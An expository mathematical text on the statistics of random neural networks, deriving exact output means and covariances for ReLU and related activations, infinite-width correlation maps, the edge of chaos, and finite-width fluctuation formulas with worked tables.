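If the input has mean zero and the units have no biases, every preactivation has mean zero and the arc-cosine formula applies to the whole layer. A bias or a shifted input can make the preactivation means nonzero, and the formula then no longer applies. The same problem arises in a second layer, because the ReLU outputs that feed it have positive means.

The region where both units are on is a wedge. Zero means are easier to handle because they put the wedge's corner at the centre of the Gaussian, so only its angle matters. Non-zero means move the corner away from the centre, and the answer then depends on two means, two variances and a covariance. Even the probability that both units are on no longer has an elementary formula. It equals the bivariate normal distribution function Φ₂(α, β; ρ), which is the probability that two standard Gaussians with correlation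 ρ fall below α and β respectively. Here α and β are the two means divided by the corresponding standard deviations.

In 2018 Bibi, Alfadly and Ghanem published a formula for the output variance of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network, but only for zero-mean inputs and hidden units without biases. Alfadly and colleagues removed both restrictions two years later. Their formula uses infinite series of Hermite polynomials and incomplete gamma functions, with one version for correlations below 1/√2 in absolute value and another for larger ones.

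Wright and colleagues' series is simpler, handles any correlation, and also applies to other activation functions, but the user still has to truncate it. For ReLUs with unit variances, a correlation of 0.5 and means between −5 and 5, they found a largest error of 0.020 with one term and 0.0004 with four. A 2019 approximation by Anqi Wu and colleagues was off by up to 0.116 on the same test.

Two groups then published a formula without a series in January 2026. Thompson and McCrory (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons*, started from the known moments of a truncated Gaussian, one restricted to the region where both units are on, and multiplied by the probability of that region. For preactivations a and b with means m_a and m_b, standard deviations s_a and s_b and covariance c, the expected product of the two ReLUs is the sum of four terms:

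(m_a m_b + c) Φ₂(α, β; ρ)

\+ s_a s_b (1 − ρ²) g₂(α, β; ρ)

\+ m_b s_a g(α) Φ( (β − ρα)/√(1 − ρ²) )

\+ m_a s_b g(β) Φ( (α − ρβ)/√(1 − ρ²) )

Here g₂ is the density of Φ₂. If both means are zero, the last two terms vanish and the first two reduce to the arc-cosine formula.

Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, derived the same expression by a different method. They write that nobody had a closed form for these covariances before, but they also cite a 1990 paper by the statistician Bengt Muthén as another way to derive the ReLU formulas. Their ReLU result is therefore new mainly in its method. The method also gives results for other activation functions, where their claim to be first is stronger.

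Kuang and Lin begin with the Gaussian error linear unit (GELU), zΦ(z), a smooth relative of ReLU. The quantity they need is E[aΦ(a) · bΦ(b)], which written out is a double integral over the plane. They never evaluate it as one. Instead they proceed in four steps:

1. Stein's identity removes the factors a and b, after splitting each into its mean and a zero-mean remainder. This leaves expectations of products of Φ, g and their derivatives.
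2. The basic product, E[Φ(a)Φ(b)], is a probability in disguise. Φ(a) is the chance that an independent standard Gaussian Z₁ falls below a, and Φ(b) is the same for a second one, Z₂. The expectation is therefore the probability that Z₁ − a and Z₂ − b are both negative. These differences are jointly Gaussian, so the answer is a value of Φ₂.
3. Products that contain g in place of Φ follow by differentiating this result with respect to the means, because g is the derivative of Φ.
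4. As λ grows, GELU(λz)/λ approaches max(z, 0), and taking that limit in the finished formula gives the covariance for ReLU.

One complication arises in the first step. The derivative of g(z) is −z g(z), so differentiating brings back a factor that Stein's identity has just removed. The remedy is to apply the identity again and solve for the unknown. With a single variable z of mean m and variance v, for example,

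E[z g(z)] = m E[g(z)] − v E[z g(z)],

and therefore E[z g(z)] = m E[g(z)]/(1 + v).

"Closed form" needs a qualification here, since Φ₂ is itself an integral. Kuang and Lin point out that common software evaluates it by random or quasi-random sampling, which would defeat the purpose. They use an older identity instead:

Φ₂(α, β; ρ) = Φ(α)Φ(β) + (1/2π) ∫ exp( −(α² + β² − 2αβ sin t) / (2 cos² t) ) dt,

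where t runs from 0 to arcsin ρ. This is a smooth one-dimensional integral over a short range, and they evaluate it with ten points.

The means have a large effect. The table below gives the values from the exact formulas for two units with equal means, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.5.

| Mean of both preactivations | Mean output | Variance | Covariance | First term of the series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
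| −1 | 0.083 | 0.068 | 0.0212 | 0.0126 |
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.341 | 0.1453 | 0.1250 |
| 1 | 1.083 | 0.751 | 0.3625 | 0.3539 |

Moving the means from −1 to 1 multiplies the covariance by 17, although the correlation between the preactivations does not change. The first term of the series approximates each unit by a straight line with slope Φ(m/s). This approximation is good for units that are usually on, so the first term accounts for 98% of the covariance when the means are 1. It accounts for only 59% when the means are −1, because the higher terms matter most for units that are usually off.

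### Which activation functions have closed forms

Besides ReLU and GELU, Kuang and Lin cover the Heaviside step function, which is 1 for positive arguments and 0 otherwise, and the probit function 2Φ(z) − 1, a smooth version of a step from −1 to 1. Their GELU result fills a gap left by Wright and colleagues, who found no closed form even for the variance of a single GELU and used the series instead.

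They also treat the sine, which needs no Gaussian integrals at all. If a and b have mean zero, variances v_a and v_b and covariance c, then

Cov(sin a, sin b) = e^(−(v_a + v_b)/2) sinh c.

Thompson and McCrory note that their approach extends to the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope instead of setting them to zero. The leaky ReLU is a weighted sum of a ReLU and a linear function, so the only new term needed is the covariance of a rectified unit with an unrectified one. Stein's identity gives Cov(max(a, 0), b) = cΦ(m_a/s_a). Isserlis's theorem already covered polynomial activations of any degree.

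The logistic sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), is the most familiar function missing from the list. Wright and colleagues report that even its mean appears to have no closed form, and they use an approximation. The softmax function, which turns a list of numbers into probabilities, differs because each output depends on every input. Kuang and Lin describe the softmax problem as apparently still open.

### The whole network

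Suppose the input has mean μ and covariance Σ. Let W be the matrix whose rows are the weight vectors wₖ, and let b be the vector of biases. The calculation then has three steps:

1. The preactivations are Gaussian with mean Wμ + b and covariance WΣWᵀ.
2. The one-unit and two-unit formulas turn these into the mean vector γ and the covariance matrix Γ of the hidden units.
3. The outputs have mean Aγ and covariance AΓAᵀ.

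No step involves an approximation. The preactivations are exactly Gaussian, and each entry of Γ depends on only two of them, whose joint distribution is determined by the five numbers in the formula. The last layer is linear, so it adds no error.

The output is not Gaussian, but the calculation doesn't depend on the shape of its distribution. The formulas give only the mean and covariance, so they can't reliably predict the probabilities of particular outputs. For example, a single ReLU with a standard Gaussian preactivation is never negative, but a Gaussian with the same mean and variance would be negative about 25% of the time. As with squaring units, the formulas are also no longer exact at a second hidden layer.

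The three steps do not require random weights. Thompson and McCrory tested the formulas on trained networks with 12 hidden units that estimate the health of lithium-ion batteries from two measurements. For 40 test cases with Gaussian measurement error, they compared the exact output mean and variance with Monte Carlo estimates. The typical discrepancy in the mean fell from 0.0022 with N = 1,000 samples to 0.00007 with N = 1,000,000, in proportion to 1/√N, as sampling error does.

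For an example by hand, take the two-unit network from the previous section, with w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and output weights 1 and −1, but with ReLUs in place of squares. For standard Gaussian input, the preactivations have unit variance and correlation 0.6. The mean output is 0.399 − 0.399 = 0. The arc-cosine formula gives the hidden units a covariance of 0.180, so the variance of the output is

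2 × (0.341 − 0.180) = 0.322.

Treating the units as independent would give 0.682, more than twice the true value. This approximation can be off by an arbitrarily large factor. In an example from Kuang and Lin, m hidden units all copy the same standard Gaussian input, and the output is their average. The output's variance is 1, but ignoring the covariances gives 1/m.

The formulas also say how stable a random network of this kind is. Take n inputs, n hidden units and n outputs, with He initialisation, no biases and standard Gaussian input. (The figures that follow are derived from the formulas above, not taken from published work.) The mean of output i for one draw of the weights is

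E[yᵢ | weights] = Σₖ Aᵢₖ |wₖ| / √(2π).

The square of the network's mean output over inputs, averaged over the weights, is 2/π, or 0.64, at every width. The mean squared output is 2, which leaves an average variance over inputs of 1.36. The one-unit network at the start had the same squared mean and variance, so widening the hidden layer does not change their proportions. About a third of the mean squared output comes from the constant part, much as in the squaring network.

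Different outputs are slightly more correlated than they were with squaring units. At large width the typical correlation is about 1.24/√n, or 0.08 at width 256, compared with 1/√n for squaring units. The difference comes from the first term of the covariance series, which is absent for squaring units whose preactivations have zero mean. Small covariances between those preactivations are squared, which makes them negligible. A ReLU passes them on at a quarter of their size, and there are enough pairs of hidden units for these contributions to add up.

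Sensitivity to perturbations has an exact formula as well. The gradient of yᵢ is the sum of Aᵢₖwₖ over the units that are on, so its mean squared length depends on how often each pair of units is on together:

E[ |∇yᵢ|² ] = Σₖₗ Aᵢₖ Aᵢₗ (wₖ·wₗ) (π − θₖₗ)/(2π),

where θₖₗ is the angle between wₖ and wₗ. Averaged over the weights, this equals 2, in agreement with the earlier argument about perturbations. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each input therefore changes the output by about 0.14, or 12% of its standard deviation over inputs. The corresponding figure for the squaring network was 14%.

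The covariance series shows how loose the Gaussian Poincaré inequality is. By Price's theorem, the mean squared gradient, which is the inequality's upper bound, is the variance series with the degree-k term multiplied by k. A squaring network has only the degree-2 term, so the bound was exactly twice its variance. In a random ReLU network, the linear term accounts for 73% of the variance on average, so the bound of 2 exceeds the variance of 1.36 by a factor of only 1.47.

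## Very wide random networks: how far apart two inputs stay

When the weights are fixed and the input is random, the exact formulas cover only one hidden layer. Averaging over the weights instead makes deep networks tractable if they are wide. At infinite width, we can compute how strongly the outputs for two fixed inputs x and x′ are correlated across random draws of the weights by applying one function once per layer. This correlation also shows how much of a typical network's output is the same for every input.

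### Why wide layers are Gaussian

Let every weight have variance σ_w²/n and every bias variance σ_b². He initialisation is the case σ_w² = 2 with no biases. For one input, unit i of the next layer has the preactivation

zᵢ = bᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ φ(zⱼ),

where the zⱼ are the preactivations of the layer below. If we hold that lower layer fixed, zᵢ is a weighted sum of independent Gaussians. It is therefore exactly Gaussian at any width, with mean 0 and variance

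σ_b² + σ_w² · (1/n) Σⱼ φ(zⱼ)²,

and the units of the new layer are independent of one another. The lower layer is random too, however, so this variance changes from one draw of the weights to the next. A mixture of Gaussians with different variances has heavier tails than a Gaussian. But the variance depends on the lower layer only through an average over n units, and as n grows, the law of large numbers pins that average to its expected value. The mixture then collapses to a single Gaussian, and the argument can start again one layer up.

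The pair zᵢ(x), zᵢ(x′) is jointly Gaussian by the same reasoning, and so are the values at any finite list of inputs. A random function with this property is a Gaussian process. If the weights are not Gaussian, the values still become jointly Gaussian as the width grows, by the central limit theorem.

Radford Neal proposed the approximation for one hidden layer in the 1990s, and Lee et al. and Matthews et al. extended it to deep networks in 2018. *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies* (Hanin, 2023) gives a short proof that holds for a broad class of activation functions and also covers the derivatives of the output with respect to the input. The depth must stay fixed while the width grows. At finite width, the corrections grow with the ratio of depth to width, L/n.

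### The variance map and the correlation map

Since the limit is Gaussian with mean zero, variances and covariances describe it completely. Write V for the variance of a preactivation. It follows the variance map

V_next = σ_b² + σ_w² E[ φ(√V u)² ],

where u is a standard Gaussian. Suppose that V has settled at a value V* that the map leaves unchanged. The correlation c between the preactivations for the two inputs then follows the correlation map

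C(c) = ( σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(a)φ(b)] ) / V*,

where a and b are Gaussians with variance V* and correlation c. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, compared both maps with simulated tanh networks of 1,000 units per layer and found close agreement. The variance typically settled within about 4 layers, while the correlation took about 20.

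Two identical inputs stay identical, so C(1) = 1. The slope of the map at that point, χ, determines what happens to two inputs that are almost identical. By Price's theorem, differentiating E[φ(a)φ(b)] with respect to c gives V* E[φ′(a)φ′(b)]. At c = 1 the two variables coincide, so

χ = σ_w² E[ φ′(√V* u)² ].

The squared distance between the two preactivations is on average 2V*(1 − c), so each layer multiplies a small squared distance by χ. There are three cases:

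- If χ < 1, nearby inputs converge. In this ordered phase, any two inputs end up with correlation 1 and the network's output is almost constant.
- If χ > 1, nearby inputs separate. In this chaotic phase, the correlation settles at some value below 1, whether the inputs started out similar or not.
- If χ = 1, the network is critical. A small distance neither grows nor shrinks to first order, and the approach to the limit is much slower. The critical values of σ_w² and σ_b² form the "edge of chaos".

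Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, turned this into a depth. Near its limit c*, the map is almost a straight line, so the remaining difference shrinks by the factor C′(c*) at each layer and decays like e^(−ℓ/ξ) after ℓ layers, with

ξ = −1 / log C′(c*).

In the ordered phase, c* = 1 and the slope C′(c*) equals χ. A slope of 0.9 gives ξ ≈ 9.5 layers, and a slope of 0.99 gives ξ ≈ 99.5 layers. At criticality, ξ is infinite.

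### tanh and ReLU

Tanh, an S-shaped activation function with values between −1 and 1, is nearly linear around zero and shows all three regimes. A tanh network without biases shrinks every input to zero when σ_w² is below 1. Larger weights push units into the curved part of the function, which separates inputs. Biases bring inputs closer together because they are the same for every input. For σ_b² = 0.09, the two effects balance at σ_w² = 1.95.

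Even at this balance, the network loses some information. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (Caesar, 2026) gives the next term in the expansion for smooth activation functions. Each layer reduces 1 − c by κ(1 − c)², where the constant κ measures how curved the activation function is over the range the preactivations occupy. Thus 1/(1 − c) grows by about κ per layer, and 1 − c falls like 1/(κℓ) with depth ℓ. For the network above, κ is about 0.23, so after 100 layers two inputs that started uncorrelated have a correlation of roughly 0.96.

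ReLU behaves differently because scaling its input by a positive constant scales its output by the same constant. Without biases, doubling σ_w² doubles both variances and the covariance, which leaves the correlation unchanged. The weight variance then determines only whether the signal as a whole grows or shrinks. He initialisation keeps the signal's size constant, and *On the Selection of Initialization and Activation Function for Deep Neural Networks* (Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau, 2018) shows that it is also the only critical point for ReLU.

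Adding biases to a ReLU network can make it ordered. With σ_w² = σ_b² = 1, the slope χ is ½ and 1 − c shrinks by at least half at every layer. Hayou and colleagues drew such networks with 10 layers of 100 units, and the outputs were almost constant across the input region. The outputs of the 20-layer ReLU networks they drew at the critical point varied much more.

### He-initialised ReLU, layer by layer

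For He initialisation, the correlation map is the arc-cosine formula with a different constant in front:

C(c) = (1/π) [ sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ ], where cos θ = c.

Two unrelated inputs have c = 0 and θ = π/2. The first hidden layer raises their correlation to 1/π ≈ 0.32, and the next three raise it to 0.49, 0.60 and 0.68. The correlation rises because ReLU outputs have a positive mean. Even when a unit's preactivations for the two inputs are unrelated, its outputs for both are positive on average, and the next matrix multiplies this shared part by the same weights.

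The rate at which c approaches 1 is easiest to find by following the angle θ. Rearranging the map gives

cos θ_next = cos θ + (sin θ − θ cos θ)/π.

For small θ, the bracket is about θ³/3, so the cosine rises by θ³/(3π). The cosine of a small angle falls at a rate of about θ as the angle grows, so the angle itself must have shrunk by about θ²/(3π). Then 1/θ grows by 1/(3π) at each layer, and after many layers

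θ ≈ 3π/ℓ and 1 − c ≈ θ²/2 ≈ 9π²/(2ℓ²).

Hayou and colleagues proved this rate, which is slower than exponential but faster than the 1/ℓ of a critical tanh network. It results from the kink in the ReLU. The slope of the map is 1 − θ/π, twice the probability that both units are on. As c moves away from 1, the slope falls in proportion to √(1 − c), whereas for a smooth activation function it falls in proportion to 1 − c. After 100 layers, 1 − c is about 0.004 for a He-initialised ReLU network, a tenth of its value in the tanh example.

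The formula describes only the late stages. At ℓ = 8 it gives 1 − c ≈ 0.69, when the map itself gives 0.17.

In a very deep ReLU network, all inputs of the same length therefore produce almost the same output. Multiplying the input by a positive number also multiplies the output by that number, so the output is close to a constant times the input's length. Hayou and colleagues saw this effect begin at a depth of 20. Standard Gaussian inputs with 256 entries nearly all have lengths within 10% of 16, so the output varies little from one input to another.

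Other activation functions can keep two inputs apart through more layers. Hayou and colleagues proved that for tanh and the smooth function Swish, z/(1 + e^(−z)), choosing a small enough bias variance on the critical line brings the correlation map arbitrarily close to C(c) = c. But this also makes the preactivations small and the network nearly linear.

### How much of the output all inputs share

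The correlation map describes averages over weights, but it also answers a question about averages over inputs. Take one network with fixed weights, and let m be the mean of one of its outputs f over random inputs. If x and x′ are independent inputs, the expectation of the product f(x)f(x′) is the product of the two expectations, so

m² = E[ f(x) f(x′) | weights ].

Now average both sides over the weights and reverse the order of averaging on the right:

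E[m²] = E over x, x′ of E[ f(x) f(x′) | x, x′ ].

The inner expectation on the right is the covariance that the correlation map computes. Two independent Gaussian inputs of large dimension are nearly perpendicular and have nearly equal lengths, so we start the map at c = 0. Under He initialisation, the mean squared output is 2. In a wide network with L hidden layers, E[m²] is therefore 2 times the correlation after L steps, and the average variance over inputs is 2 − E[m²]. Iterating the map gives the values in the table below.

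| Hidden layers | Correlation of two unrelated inputs | Average of m² | Average variance over inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 1.36 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 1.21 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 1.36 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.95 | 0.05 |

The first row matches the exact result for one hidden layer. After four hidden layers, about 68% of the mean squared output is a constant that all Gaussian inputs share. *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions* reports the same correspondence for the speed of convergence, with one depth scale governing both the second moments across an ensemble of networks and the squared means over data within a single network.

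Across draws of the weights, the constant m is approximately Gaussian with mean 0, and its standard deviation at four hidden layers is 1.17. The theory predicts the typical size of m but not its value for a given network. Always guessing zero would give a variance-normalised error of 1.36/0.64 ≈ 2.1 at four hidden layers and about 5 at eight, while using the output of a single run of the network as the estimate gives an error of 1.

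A deep ReLU network's output hardly varies across inputs, but it is not correspondingly stable under small perturbations. The variance over inputs falls with depth while the mean squared gradient stays at 2, so the Gaussian Poincaré bound on the variance is too large by a factor of about 3 at four hidden layers and about 40 at 32. Input noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 changed the output by 12% of its standard deviation over inputs at one hidden layer. In the infinite-width limit, this rises to 17% at four layers and 47% at 32. Large differences between inputs shrink as they pass through the network, while small ones nearly keep their size, so noise makes up a growing share of the remaining variation.

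### When covariances decay to zero

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, asked which activation functions have the opposite effect and make the outputs for different inputs nearly independent. They consider networks without biases and choose the weight variance so that every preactivation has variance 1. Expanding φ in Hermite polynomials then turns the correlation map into a power series,

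C(c) = p₀ + p₁c + p₂c² + …,

where p_k is the share of E[φ(u)²] that comes from the polynomial of degree k. These shares are never negative and they add up to 1.

The constant term is p₀ = E[φ(u)]²/E[φ(u)²]. If φ has a non-zero mean under a standard Gaussian, then C(0) is positive, so 0 is not a fixed point. If the mean is zero, 0 is a fixed point. Because no coefficient is negative, C is convex between 0 and 1. It meets the diagonal at both ends, so if φ is nonlinear, it lies strictly below the diagonal between them, and each layer lowers a positive correlation towards 0. Higher powers of a negative correlation are greater than the correlation itself, so a negative correlation rises and also converges to 0. Close to 0, each layer multiplies the correlation by about p₁, which is less than 1, so the correlation decays exponentially.

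Covariances therefore decay to zero exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and has mean zero. Tanh meets this condition, but ReLU and GELU do so only if one subtracts their means. For ReLU with its mean of 0.399 subtracted, p₁ is 0.73, so small correlations halve roughly every two layers. For tanh with unit-variance preactivations, p₁ is 0.93, so they halve about every ten layers.

A wide network with such an activation function also has a mean output close to zero over Gaussian inputs, because of the link between the two averages. However, the shift makes the network less stable under perturbation. The slope at c = 1, E[φ′(u)²]/E[φ(u)²], is 1 for ReLU but 0.5/0.341 ≈ 1.47 for the shifted version. Each layer of the shifted network then increases the mean square of a small perturbation by 47%, so the network is in the chaotic phase.

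In a network of finite width, the decay also stops at some point, because corrections of order 1/n remain at any depth. Dunbar and Aaronson estimate that the width must grow exponentially with depth to keep these corrections below an exponentially small covariance. For networks of practical size, the outputs are only approximately independent.

The paper aims to restate a conjecture from ARC, roughly that whenever a random computation has a very unlikely property, a short explanation exists that a computer can check. In the paper's version, the computation is a tanh network with n inputs and n outputs, and the property is that none of the 2ⁿ input strings of +1s and −1s makes every output negative. The paper takes no position on whether the conjecture is true. As stated, though, the property does not look rare. If the outputs were independent, each string would make all n outputs negative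 with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so one string would do so on average, and about 37% of networks would have none. But the conjecture allows explanations to exist for at most 1% of random networks. The network would need fewer outputs or more inputs for the property to be rare enough.

### Residual networks and transformers

A residual network adds each layer's result to that layer's input. If the added part is scaled by 1/√L, where L is the number of layers, the total change stays finite as L grows. *Commutative Width and Depth Scaling in Deep Neural Networks (2023)* shows that the covariance between two inputs then converges to a limit as width and depth grow together. The error shrinks like 1/√n in the width n and 1/L in the depth L.

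In a residual network of L ReLU layers with He weights, each layer moves the correlation c between two inputs a fraction 1/L of the way towards C(c), where C is the correlation map. As L grows, the correlation approaches the solution of dc/dt = C(c) − c, where t is the fraction of the network already passed. Two unrelated inputs end with a correlation of about 0.25 even after thousands of layers, which is less than after one ordinary hidden layer.

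Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, process a sequence of tokens (pieces of text), and their attention layers replace each token's vector with a weighted average over the sequence. The important correlation here is between tokens of the same sequence. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) derives the map for this correlation, assuming random weights and very long sequences. The averaging weights depend on random scores with standard deviation β√(log T), where T is the sequence length. The behaviour changes abruptly at a critical β, which is √2 for unrelated tokens of unit variance.

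Below the critical value, every token attends almost equally to all the others, so all tokens receive the same average and become indistinguishable. This failure is called rank collapse. Above the critical value, each token attends to a few others determined by the random weights, which preserves differences but makes training unstable. The remedy is to combine small scores with strong residual connections, which must be stronger in deeper networks. In tests, a 60-layer model failed to train when initialised in either failure region, as predicted.

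Koubbi, Geshkovski and Rigollet (2026), in *Homogenized Transformers*, prove that tokens can cluster even when every layer mixes them in a different random way. They treat depth as time and show that, with suitable scaling, the tokens of an attention-only transformer follow a stochastic differential equation. For Gaussian weights, they use the equation to identify combinations of dimension, sequence length and attention sharpness that reduce the clustering.

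### What the maps imply for training

Training adjusts the weights using gradients computed backwards through the network. Each layer multiplies the expected squared gradient by the same χ, so gradients vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic phase. Schoenholz and colleagues confirmed this in random networks with 240 layers. They then trained tanh networks with 10 to 300 layers on two standard image collections. Training worked up to a depth of about 6ξ on both collections and with two training algorithms. They had no explanation for the factor of 6.

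The same theory predicted the effect of dropout, which switches off random units during training. Two copies of one input lose different units, so they drift apart. As a result, c = 1 is no longer a fixed point, and no setting makes ξ infinite. Dropping 1% of the units limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers.

These experiments test whether a network can fit its training data, and give little evidence of how well it performs on new data. The best initialisation also depends on the width. Caesar found that a typical tanh network of finite width needs a slightly larger weight variance than the infinite-width theory gives. Correcting for this at width 64 improved accuracy slightly in shallow networks and greatly in deep ones.

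The Gaussian limit is also a poor guide to what a network learns. In the standard infinite-width limit, the weights move so little during training that the network behaves like its linear approximation around the initial weights, and those random weights determine the whole course of training. Hanin points out that such a network, unlike real networks, cannot learn features from its data.

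## Random networks of finite width: variation between initialisations

In the infinite-width limit, each preactivation's variance is the same for every draw of the weights. At finite width, the variance depends on the draw, and deviations from the limit multiply with depth. Two networks with the same shape and weights drawn from the same distribution can therefore respond to the same input on very different scales. One can measure this effect by fixing an input and averaging over the weights.

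### The squared length of the activations

Let q be the mean squared activation in a layer, which is the squared length of the activation vector divided by n. The simplest case is a deep linear network, where φ(z) = z and the weights have variance 1/n. If we hold one layer fixed, the units of the next are independent Gaussians with variance q. Writing them as √q · uⱼ, with standard Gaussian uⱼ, gives

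q_next = q · R, with R = (u₁² + … + uₙ²)/n.

Each u² has mean 1 and variance 2, so E[R] = 1 and E[R²] = 1 + 2/n. The distribution of R is the same whatever the layer below looks like, so the factors from different layers are independent and their moments multiply:

E[q_L²] / E[q_L]² = (1 + 2/n)ᴸ.

The left-hand side is the normalised fourth moment of the activations' length. It would equal 1 if every draw of the weights gave the same length.

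For a ReLU network with He initialisation, the preactivations have variance 2q, so R is the average of 2 max(uⱼ, 0)² over the layer. Its mean is again 1. The second moment of each term is 4 × ½ × 3 = 6, so the variance is 5 and

E[q_L²] / E[q_L]² = (1 + 5/n)ᴸ.

The increase from 2 to 5 has two causes. About half the units are off, so the average runs over only n/2 Gaussians, which raises the 2 to 4. The number of active units also varies between draws, which adds 1. Hanin gives the corresponding number for leaky ReLUs. It lies between 2 and 5, and is 3.08 when the slope for negative inputs is 0.5.

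Both formulas are exact at every width and depth.

| Width n | Depth L | L/n | Linear | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 8 | 1/32 | 1.06 | 1.17 |
| 256 | 32 | 1/8 | 1.28 | 1.86 |
| 1,024 | 128 | 1/8 | 1.28 | 1.87 |
| 32 | 8 | 1/4 | 1.62 | 3.19 |
| 32 | 32 | 1 | 6.96 | 104 |

Subtracting 1 gives the variance of q divided by its squared mean. For a ReLU network of depth 32, the standard deviation of q across draws is 93% of its mean at width 256 and ten times its mean at width 32.

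### Depth relative to width

The second and third rows of the table nearly agree, although one network is four times as deep as the other. Each layer contributes a relative variance of 5/n, so L layers contribute about 5L/n. When n is large, (1 + 5/n)ᴸ is close to e^(5L/n), which depends only on the ratio of depth to width. A 32-layer network varies little between initialisations at width 4,096, where (1 + 5/n)ᴸ is 1.04, but varies greatly at width 32.

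If the layers have different widths, the sum 1/n₁ + … + 1/n_L replaces L/n, so one narrow layer can contribute most of the variation. To first order, a single layer of 8 units adds as much variation as 32 layers of 256 units each.

For an input with mean square 1, log q after L layers is a sum of L independent terms log R. By the central limit theorem, this sum becomes approximately Gaussian as the network gets deeper, so q becomes approximately log-normal. (This ignores the chance of 2⁻ⁿ per layer that every ReLU is off, which would make q zero.) Each term has a variance of about 5/n and, because E[R] = 1 and the logarithm is concave, a negative mean of about −5/(2n). Log q therefore has a mean of about −5L/(2n) and a variance of about 5L/n.

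Bahri and colleagues derive the same behaviour for linear networks, with 2 in place of 5, although the mean and variance in their lectures are too small by a factor of two. *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), by Boris Hanin and Mihai Nica, proves the log-normal approximation for products of random matrices whose number and size grow together, including products in which random rows are set to zero, as happens in ReLU networks.

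A log-normal variable has a median below its mean. At L/n = 1/8, the median of q is 0.73, and about two thirds of networks fall between 0.33 and 1.6. At L/n = 1, the median is only 0.08, and about 13% of networks exceed the mean of 1. He initialisation preserves the signal's size on average over the weights, but in a typical network as deep as it is wide, the signal shrinks to less than a tenth of its initial size. A few networks with enormous activations keep the mean at 1.

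The fourth moment depends on even rarer draws. In the log-normal limit at L/n = 1, half of E[q²] comes from the roughly four in a million networks whose q is more than 1,800 times the mean. An estimate from a few thousand simulated networks would almost certainly be far too low.

### Outputs that are uncorrelated but dependent

Given the last hidden layer, the outputs for one input are independent Gaussians that all have the same variance S = 2q_L. We can write them as yᵢ = √S · gᵢ, with independent standard Gaussians gᵢ. The product yᵢyⱼ of two different outputs averages to zero, so across draws of the weights the outputs are uncorrelated. They are still dependent, because the random scale S is common to all of them:

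Cov(yᵢ², yⱼ²) = E[S²] − E[S]² = Var(S).

If one output is unusually large, the others probably are too. At width 256 and depth 32, the squares of two outputs have a correlation of 0.19. (Over random inputs to one fixed network, by contrast, different outputs do correlate.)

The same variance supplies the fourth cumulant. For a single output,

κ(yᵢ, yᵢ, yᵢ, yᵢ) = E[yᵢ⁴] − 3E[yᵢ²]² = 3 Var(S),

and for two different outputs κ(yᵢ, yᵢ, yⱼ, yⱼ) = Var(S). Dividing by the squared variance of an output gives 3[(1 + 5/n)ᴸ − 1] for a single output, or about 15L/n when L/n is small. At fixed depth, this departure from Gaussian behaviour is of order 1/n.

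Lu (2023), in *Bayesian inference with finitely wide neural networks*, considers predicting a random network's output at one input from its output at another. In a finite network, unlike a Gaussian process, the uncertainty of the prediction depends on the value observed, because a large output suggests a large scale. Lu's example has one hidden layer of N cosine units with random phases, whose fourth cumulant is 3/(2N) when the output has unit variance. With N = 100 and a correlation of 0.5 between the two outputs, observing a value two standard deviations from zero raises the predicted variance by 1.3%, and observing zero lowers it by 0.4%. The effect is weak because a squared cosine has a relative variance of only ½, compared with 5 for a squared ReLU.

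### Hanin's recursion for the fourth cumulant

The exact product formula holds for ReLU and linear networks because scaling their input scales their output. For other activation functions, R depends on the layer below, and one has to track the fourth cumulant from layer to layer.

As in the previous section, the preactivations in layer ℓ + 1 have the following variance once we know the activations of layer ℓ:

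S_ℓ = σ_b² + σ_w² · (1/n) Σⱼ φ(zⱼ)².

Its variance over draws, κ_ℓ = Var(S_ℓ), is one third of the fourth cumulant of a preactivation in layer ℓ + 1. Hanin derives a recursion for κ_ℓ by expanding the Fourier transform of the preactivations' distribution. The leading terms also follow from a shorter argument:

1. S_ℓ contains an average of n terms with identical distributions. Its variance is therefore σ_w⁴ times (1/n) Var(φ(z₁)²) + (1 − 1/n) Cov(φ(z₁)², φ(z₂)²).
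2. In the first term, we can treat z₁ as a Gaussian with its infinite-width variance V. The error is only of order 1/n².
3. The covariance in the second term exists only because z₁ and z₂ share the random variance S_ℓ₋₁. Once we know S_ℓ₋₁, they are independent, and the mean of σ_b² + σ_w²φ(z)² is F(S_ℓ₋₁), where F is the variance map of the previous section. So σ_w⁴ times the covariance is exactly the variance of F(S_ℓ₋₁).
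4. For large n, S_ℓ₋₁ stays close to V, so we can replace F by its tangent there. If the tangent has slope χ∥, the variance of F(S_ℓ₋₁) is about χ∥² κ_ℓ₋₁.

Together these give

κ_ℓ = (σ_w⁴/n) Var( φ(√V u)² ) + χ∥² κ_ℓ₋₁ + O(1/n²).

Each layer adds new variation of order 1/n and multiplies the variation from earlier layers by χ∥². Fluctuations from early layers therefore decay with depth if χ∥ is below 1 and grow exponentially if it is above 1. A critical network has χ∥ = 1, at least in the limit of large depth, and the contributions then accumulate in proportion to L/n.

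For He-initialised ReLU, V is constant, χ∥ is exactly 1 and the first term is 5V²/n. The solution κ_L = 5LV²/n is the first-order part of the exact formula.

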